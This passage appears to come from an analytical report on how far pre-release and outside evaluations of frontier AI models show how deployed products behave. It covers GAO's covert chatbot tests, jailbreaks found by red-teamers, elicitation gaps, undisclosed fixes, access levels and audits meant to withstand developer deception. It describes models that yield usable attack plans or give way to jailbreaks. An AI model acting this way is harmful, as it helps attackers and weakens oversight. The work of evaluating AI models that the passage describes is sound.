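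OpenAI took a different approach. In its letter to GAO, it reported reviewing 325 ChatGPT responses and finding that three fell short of its current policy expectations, according to Brinsa. That is a failure rate of about 0.9% per reply. If each reply failed independently at this rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 replies would be

1 − (1 − 3/325)^100 ≈ 60%

Real failures are not independent, because one answer influences the next and an attacker chooses requests that are likely to cause failures. The calculation still shows why a low failure rate per reply is weak evidence that a long conversation will be free of failures.

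OpenAI and GAO also judged different things. OpenAI compared each reply with its policies, while GAO asked whether the information as a whole would help someone carry out an attack. Several replies that each comply with a policy could add up to a usable plan, so both could be right about the same conversation. GAO's measure is closer to the harm the safeguards are supposed to prevent, because people can ask the product hundreds of questions.

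SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release. As Mascaro quotes the statement, the company did not claim that GAO's set-up was unrepresentative.

### What testing a live product leaves open

A tester with an ordinary account gets the same weights, instructions, tools and safeguards as other customers with that type of account. The subscription also sets the usage budget. Because GAO tested through such an account, a developer can hardly object that it used the wrong version or harness or switched off the safeguards, at least for that type of account on the dates of the tests.

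ABC News reports that GAO ran the experiment only once with each platform, so chance could have affected the results. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. If all four platforms were equally vulnerable, four successes in four attempts would put the rate above about 40%. The results are therefore strong evidence that the weakness was common, but poor evidence about any single product. GAO also withheld which company's platform produced which result and gave each platform only one scenario, so nobody can use the results to rank the four.

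A covert tester also gives up much of the control that makes pre-release tests informative, including the use of a helpful-only version. In a live product, a poor plan might come from a model that lacks the knowledge, a partial refusal or a filter that removed the best parts. Readers cannot tell which of these caused the errors that GAO found. The product can also change between two sessions without the tester knowing.

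GAO also did not measure how much the chatbots helped beyond what other sources offer. It acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. All four of its tests used an AI platform, but measuring the time saved would have required a comparison group doing the same task with only a search engine.

Finally, a live test comes too late to inform the release decision. Its best use is to check the forecasts and safeguard claims that the developer made before release. Those claims must state how much effort the safeguards should withstand. If a developer promised only "robust" safeguards, the claim is too vague to confirm or refute with GAO's 12 hours.

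### Findings without a public response

When an outside test finds a serious problem, a developer can fix it, dispute the result or say nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, counted how often companies documented a fix. It covered reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed the findings in stages.

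| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

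The last figure is 86% of the significant findings. Casper and colleagues used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so a company can't easily dismiss the list as based on someone else's standards.

Under their strict definition, a company has responded only if it adopted a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. It must also have documented the mitigation publicly and explicitly attributed it. If a government institute reported a jailbreak in March and the developer blocked it in April, the fix would not count without that documentation and attribution.

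- If the developer publishes a note saying that it added a filter because of the institute's report, the finding has a response, provided the filter is proportionate to the risk.
- If the note mentions only "improved safeguards", the finding has no response, because the note is neither specific nor attributed.
- If the developer adds the filter and publishes nothing, the finding has no response.
- If the developer shows that the institute tested an old checkpoint and that the released model blocks the attack, the finding still has no response, because a rebuttal is not a mitigation.

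The 154 findings could therefore include problems that companies ignored, problems they fixed without saying so, and results that never applied to the product. GAO's report came out too late for the study, but general assurances like those in the companies' replies would not have met the definition anyway.

A developer may have ordinary reasons not to disclose a repair. A detailed account of a new filter could help people evade it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A developer may also replace a whole model before addressing a particular finding, and may not know which of many changes removed the problem.

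Some findings may never reach the developers they concern. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argued that independent researchers lacked legal protection and a shared channel for reporting flaws. Many reported nothing, while others told only one developer about a flaw that affected several. This better explains a company's silence about a university team's result than its silence about a government institute's report, which a frontier developer would be expected to read.

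Outsiders can rarely find out which explanation is right. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers hold most of the data, logs and model access that evaluators need, and so largely control what gets tested and what becomes public. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have been done without access to developers' live internal systems. Without that access, an evaluator can check whether an old jailbreak still works, but not whether the company changed its internal monitoring.

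For developers to have acted on at least half of the 179 findings, they would need to have acted on 90. The public record shows action on 25, so they would have to have fixed another 65 without disclosing it, or about 42% of the 154 findings for which they documented no specific response. The study offers no way to rule this out, but it is a lot to assume without evidence.

The count of 25 documented responses may also overstate the number of effective repairs, because a company could announce a specific filter and credit the evaluator without solving the problem. AISI kept finding new jailbreaks in Sol as OpenAI fixed the old ones.

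The Belfer Center study also found documented uptake in government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Casper and colleagues compared this with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent. If developers had to answer each significant finding, they could also use their answer to argue that a test did not represent their product, and evaluators could check that claim.

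## How evaluators try to make results representative

Many of these disputes began with differences between the test set-up and the product. Evaluators can remove some of these differences before release. For the others, they can measure how much the difference matters or allow for it in their conclusions.

### Testing the final weights

The most direct approach is to test the weights that customers will get. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but in September it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 from a snapshot. METR notes that its later study of Anthropic calls this snapshot "Model 3 Early", so readers can match each result to a version. The first Mythos Preview results had no such label.

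The main drawback of testing the final weights is the time it takes. A developer that wants to release a model soon after training ends can give testers the finished model for a few days or an unfinished one for weeks. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may change so much in that time that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

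Testers often get less time than that. Apollo and UK AISI had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

As a compromise, evaluators can run the slow tests on an early checkpoint and then repeat some quick ones on the final weights. Anthropic did something similar in its biology trials of Mythos Preview. However, quick tests can reveal changes only in the skills they cover, and testers usually have to take the developer's word that a checkpoint is final.

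### Removing refusals and adding a second harness

Testing a helpful-only version of a model keeps refusals from hiding what the model can do. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic used one to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

Sharing such a version is risky because, as Charnock and colleagues note, a malicious evaluator could use it to carry out a cyberattack. Its results also don't show how often the product refuses, so Anthropic tested that separately, with the ordinary model working as an agent. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the rates customers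 see could differ.

To account for differences between harnesses, a tester can run the model in both a standard harness and the developer's own, as METR did when it compared its default harnesses with Claude Code and Codex. Adding a second harness roughly doubles the number of runs, and someone has to connect it properly to the test. The tester should also publish both scores, because reporting only the higher one can overstate the model's ability by chance. If a model would solve half of 100 tasks in either harness, the overstatement could average up to about 3 points. Testing in both harnesses still doesn't cover the software customers build for themselves.

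### Budget curves, lower bounds and margins

A single score at a single budget hides whether more tokens would have helped. Testers can show this by plotting the score against the budget. Suppose a model solves the following numbers of tasks out of 100 (the figures are invented):

| Tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 20 |
| 10 million | 26 |
| 20 million | 32 |
| 40 million | 38 |

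Each doubling adds 6 tasks. If *b* is the budget in millions of tokens, the score is

*S*(*b*) = 20 + 6 × log₂(*b* / 5)

If the pattern continued, the model would solve 50 tasks at 160 million tokens.

The tester can get the whole curve by running every task once with 40 million tokens and recording when the model solves it. A task solved after 7 million tokens then counts as solved at 10 million and above. Separate runs at all four budgets could use up to 75 million tokens per task. The single-run method fails if the model has access to its budget, because it might work differently with 5 million tokens than with 40 million. 100 runs would cost about $1,000 at the roughly $10 per run that AISI paid for its narrow hacking tasks.

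The tester in this example can't tell from a rising curve where it will level off. They can report only that the model solves at least 38 tasks when given 40 million tokens. That is accurate but of little help to someone who needs to be sure the model can't solve 50.

A result can also be a lower bound because the tester has run out of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish the bound. It still judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgment partly on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time,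 more evaluations and more information from the developer.

Adding a safety margin to a test score, which is a lower bound on what the model can do, gives developers an estimate they can act on. If the danger threshold in the example is 50 tasks, a margin of 10 leaves the model below it and a margin of 15 puts it above, so the decision depends on the size of the margin, and nobody has measured how large it should be. Past gains from better elicitation are a useful guide, but some were very large. Switching to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard by 36 points, so even a seemingly generous margin of 20 points would have been far too small.

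Developers can also add a margin to their safeguards. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce its classifiers' false positives. A wider margin makes the filters block more harmless requests, which gives the developer a commercial reason to narrow it later.

### Retesting models when the test changes

Evaluators also have to retest models when they change the test itself. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes one such change. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53 others. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or flaws that made cheating easy. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

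METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old uncertainty intervals, but some were far from the old values. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The models were the same, so the differences came from the test and from chance.

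To find out how much the software contributed, METR ran three models on both sets of tasks in both frameworks. The results for o3 were:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Moving to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. The intervals around all four horizon estimates are wide, but a paired comparison on the old tasks found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR thinks Vivaria's harness drew slightly stronger performance from those two models. It attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and random noise, and a small share to the software.

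The new tasks also lowered METR's estimate of how long the leading horizon takes to double, from 165 days to 131 among models released since 2023. Starting from a horizon of 2 hours, the older trend predicts about 9 hours a year later and the newer one about 14. METR believes the new suite is better, but says the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The date when the trend predicts a model will cross a threshold therefore depends on METR's choice of tasks.

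The larger suite made estimates for strong models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take at least 8 hours, and relied on estimates of how long a person would need for the rest.

Retesting a model after release also lets the tester use the version customers have, but it is the easiest measure for evaluators to put off. METR says it may publish a model's time horizon some time after release, or skip the model entirely, because its capacity is limited. Charnock and colleagues add that usage limits on the public product can make an outsider's sample too small. A developer can retest in ways an outsider can't. OpenAI, for example, compares its Deployment Simulation forecasts with real traffic.

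### METR's report on Claude Opus 5.5

METR's (2026) report on Opus 5.5 illustrates several of these measures and their limits. METR published it on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model. It examined whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had API access for 10 business days, half the period in the EU's Code, and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

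METR called the evaluation preliminary. It said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that its summary did not assess the model's alignment. The evaluation therefore provides evidence about what Opus 5.5 can do for researchers inside Anthropic, but little evidence about what customers will encounter, such as how often the model deletes their files or resists a jailbreak.

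Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that outside evaluators, including METR and a group called Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The next sentence reports that Opus 5.5 did better on Anthropic's own behavioural audit than any other model the company had tested. A reader could easily miss how narrow METR's evaluation was. It neither supports nor contradicts the audit result.

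Anthropic draws a narrower conclusion from the outside work in the system card, saying that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and that external testing was consistent with this. METR drafted its own summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

METR now also relies heavily on the developer's own measurements. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It supplemented these with its own tests. Relying on Anthropic's scores is a sensible use of METR's time, because no outside team could run 212 benchmarks properly in 10 days. But any flaw in Anthropic's harness or budgets carries over into METR's conclusions unless METR notices it.

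### What developers' reports leave out

Outsiders who don't run their own tests have to judge from the published report whether a result applies to the product. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists what they need to know. Its 28 criteria include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods and the results under other conditions.

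*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used the standard to compare the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met 8 and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the remaining 7. None gave full details of elicitation, an example question, or the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

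A test's answer format can affect whether it shows a difference between models. In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which models chose a single answer from several options. When the test's creators later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers had no way to know that this format might fail to show an improvement.

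Reed and colleagues also helped to write STREAM, the standard they measured the companies against. Before finalising their findings, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. Three reports from one season can't represent current practice, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

Other critics of the 2025 reports went further and argued that the published results often failed to support the companies' safety claims. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities, but gave no human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This doesn't prove the model was dangerous, since answering multiple-choice questions is very different from building a weapon,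 but Google DeepMind needed to explain why such high scores were reassuring.

Critics also complained of weak elicitation. On part of the research benchmark RE-Bench, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. On one set of hacking tests, outside researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model was not dangerous at hacking turned out to be right, but the test could not support it.

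The companies can partly answer these criticisms. Many of them weigh several kinds of evidence together, and Reed and colleagues accept that this can be justified and is hard to reduce to a rule fixed in advance. Where a full description of the elicitation could help attackers or competitors, they suggest that the developer could show the details to an outside party, who would publicly confirm that the elicitation followed good practice. They also think a company could publish which results would change its mind without committing to act on them. OpenAI already sets such indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests.

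### What safety policies promise about later improvements

A model can become more dangerous after its test if someone builds a better harness or finds a new attack. A company's safety policy could address this by adding a margin to its thresholds and requiring new checks as tools improve. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for both measures when they assessed 12 companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

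The median score was 18%. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The part of the standard on analysing risk, where the median was 17%, includes margins. The part on treating risk, where the median was 21%, includes checking that safeguards still work as harnesses and attacks improve. Both parts cover many other requirements, so these medians are only a rough guide to how well the policies account for later improvements.

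Scores are low partly because the comparison is demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules. But a company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could do much better without inventing anything. Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. If better elicitation later pushed a model over a threshold, an outsider often couldn't tell from the policy what the company had promised to do. The study assessed written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

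### What more access would let an evaluator say

Charnock and colleagues describe an outsider's access in terms of the model, the information about it and the time allowed, and combine the first two into three levels. The last column of the table applies these levels to the question of whether test results hold for deployed systems.

| Level | Access | What the evaluator could say about the product |
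|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Can query the model and see its replies; knows the system prompt and the tools | The tested version has a certain ability or weakness. A failure to find one is weak evidence |
| AL2 | Can also fine-tune the model, see some of its internal activity and learn how the product is configured | The same, with better evidence that an ability is absent and a closer match to the product's settings |
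| AL3 | Can also inspect and change the model's internals, test the filters directly and learn how the product's harness is built | How the model, harness and filters each contribute to a result |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 could suit a minor update, AL2 a large jump in capability, and AL3 a release decision that depends on the outside evaluators' results. Deeper access increases the risk of leaks and takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to supervise it.

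Even full access to a model does not guarantee that customers will get the same one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. One of the problems it describes is "configuration drift", in which a company keeps the same weights but changes the system prompt, filters, tools or the rules that send requests to different models. Any of these changes can make an accurate test result misleading.

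| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors could say | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | They found no sign of a certain danger in the version they tested | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | They reproduced some of the company's tests, and the audited model is the deployed one | Problems in areas they did not sample; deliberate concealment |
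| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Their findings still hold as the company changes its systems | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Their findings hold even if the company is trying to deceive them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the best of current practice, recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo, and these organisations could gain work and influence if audits became normal.

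The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the most useful for transfer, because auditors then check that they tested the right model. Brundage and colleagues propose doing this with statistical signatures. For example, auditors could send the same prompts to the audited model and the product, then compare how often each gives certain replies. If one gives a particular reply 60% of the time and the other 50%, auditors would need just under 400 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with that prompt alone. Using many prompts would make the check much more sensitive.

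A mismatch would show that something differs, but the cause could be the weights, the system prompt or a filter. A match would hold only until the next update. If auditors had matched Sol to ChatGPT in July, OpenAI's August update would have made that finding outdated within weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and want each audit to lapse when those conditions change.

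### What governments require

European and American rules leave much of this to negotiation. The EU's Code calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels partly to fill this gap. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies, including how they manage the risks of internal use. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy. However, a vague policy is harder to violate than a precise one, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

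In the United States, CAISI's pre-release tests depend on its agreements with individual developers. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside testing up to December 2025 and found that participation was voluntary and that evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Without those terms, readers can't tell whether a government centre that tested a model had the final weights, whether the filters were on, or who could block publication.

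Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill can also lose pre-release access altogether. If a developer stopped sending models to AISI before release, AISI could test only the public product, as GAO did, and would face the same limits on what it could learn.

### Redacted evidence and withdrawn models

Confidentiality limits what readers can check even when an evaluator has deep access. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information behind them. Anthropic said it meant to remove details that could accelerate other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

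This is much better than silent editing, because readers know where they are relying on METR's judgment. They still can't check that judgment, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Giving a second evaluator the same access could show whether another team would reach the same conclusion, but it would double the developer's supervision work and increase the risk of a leak.

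Test results also become harder to check once a model is withdrawn. One reason METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1 was that some were no longer publicly available. It had run the new tasks on o1-preview and an early GPT-4 version before they were withdrawn, but only in Vivaria, so nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat those runs in Inspect. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the same model after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat their tests. Developers would have to store the old weights and keep them running for a few users. Without that access, outsiders can't check the original score of a version that was never released, such as the o3 that OpenAI tested in December 2024.
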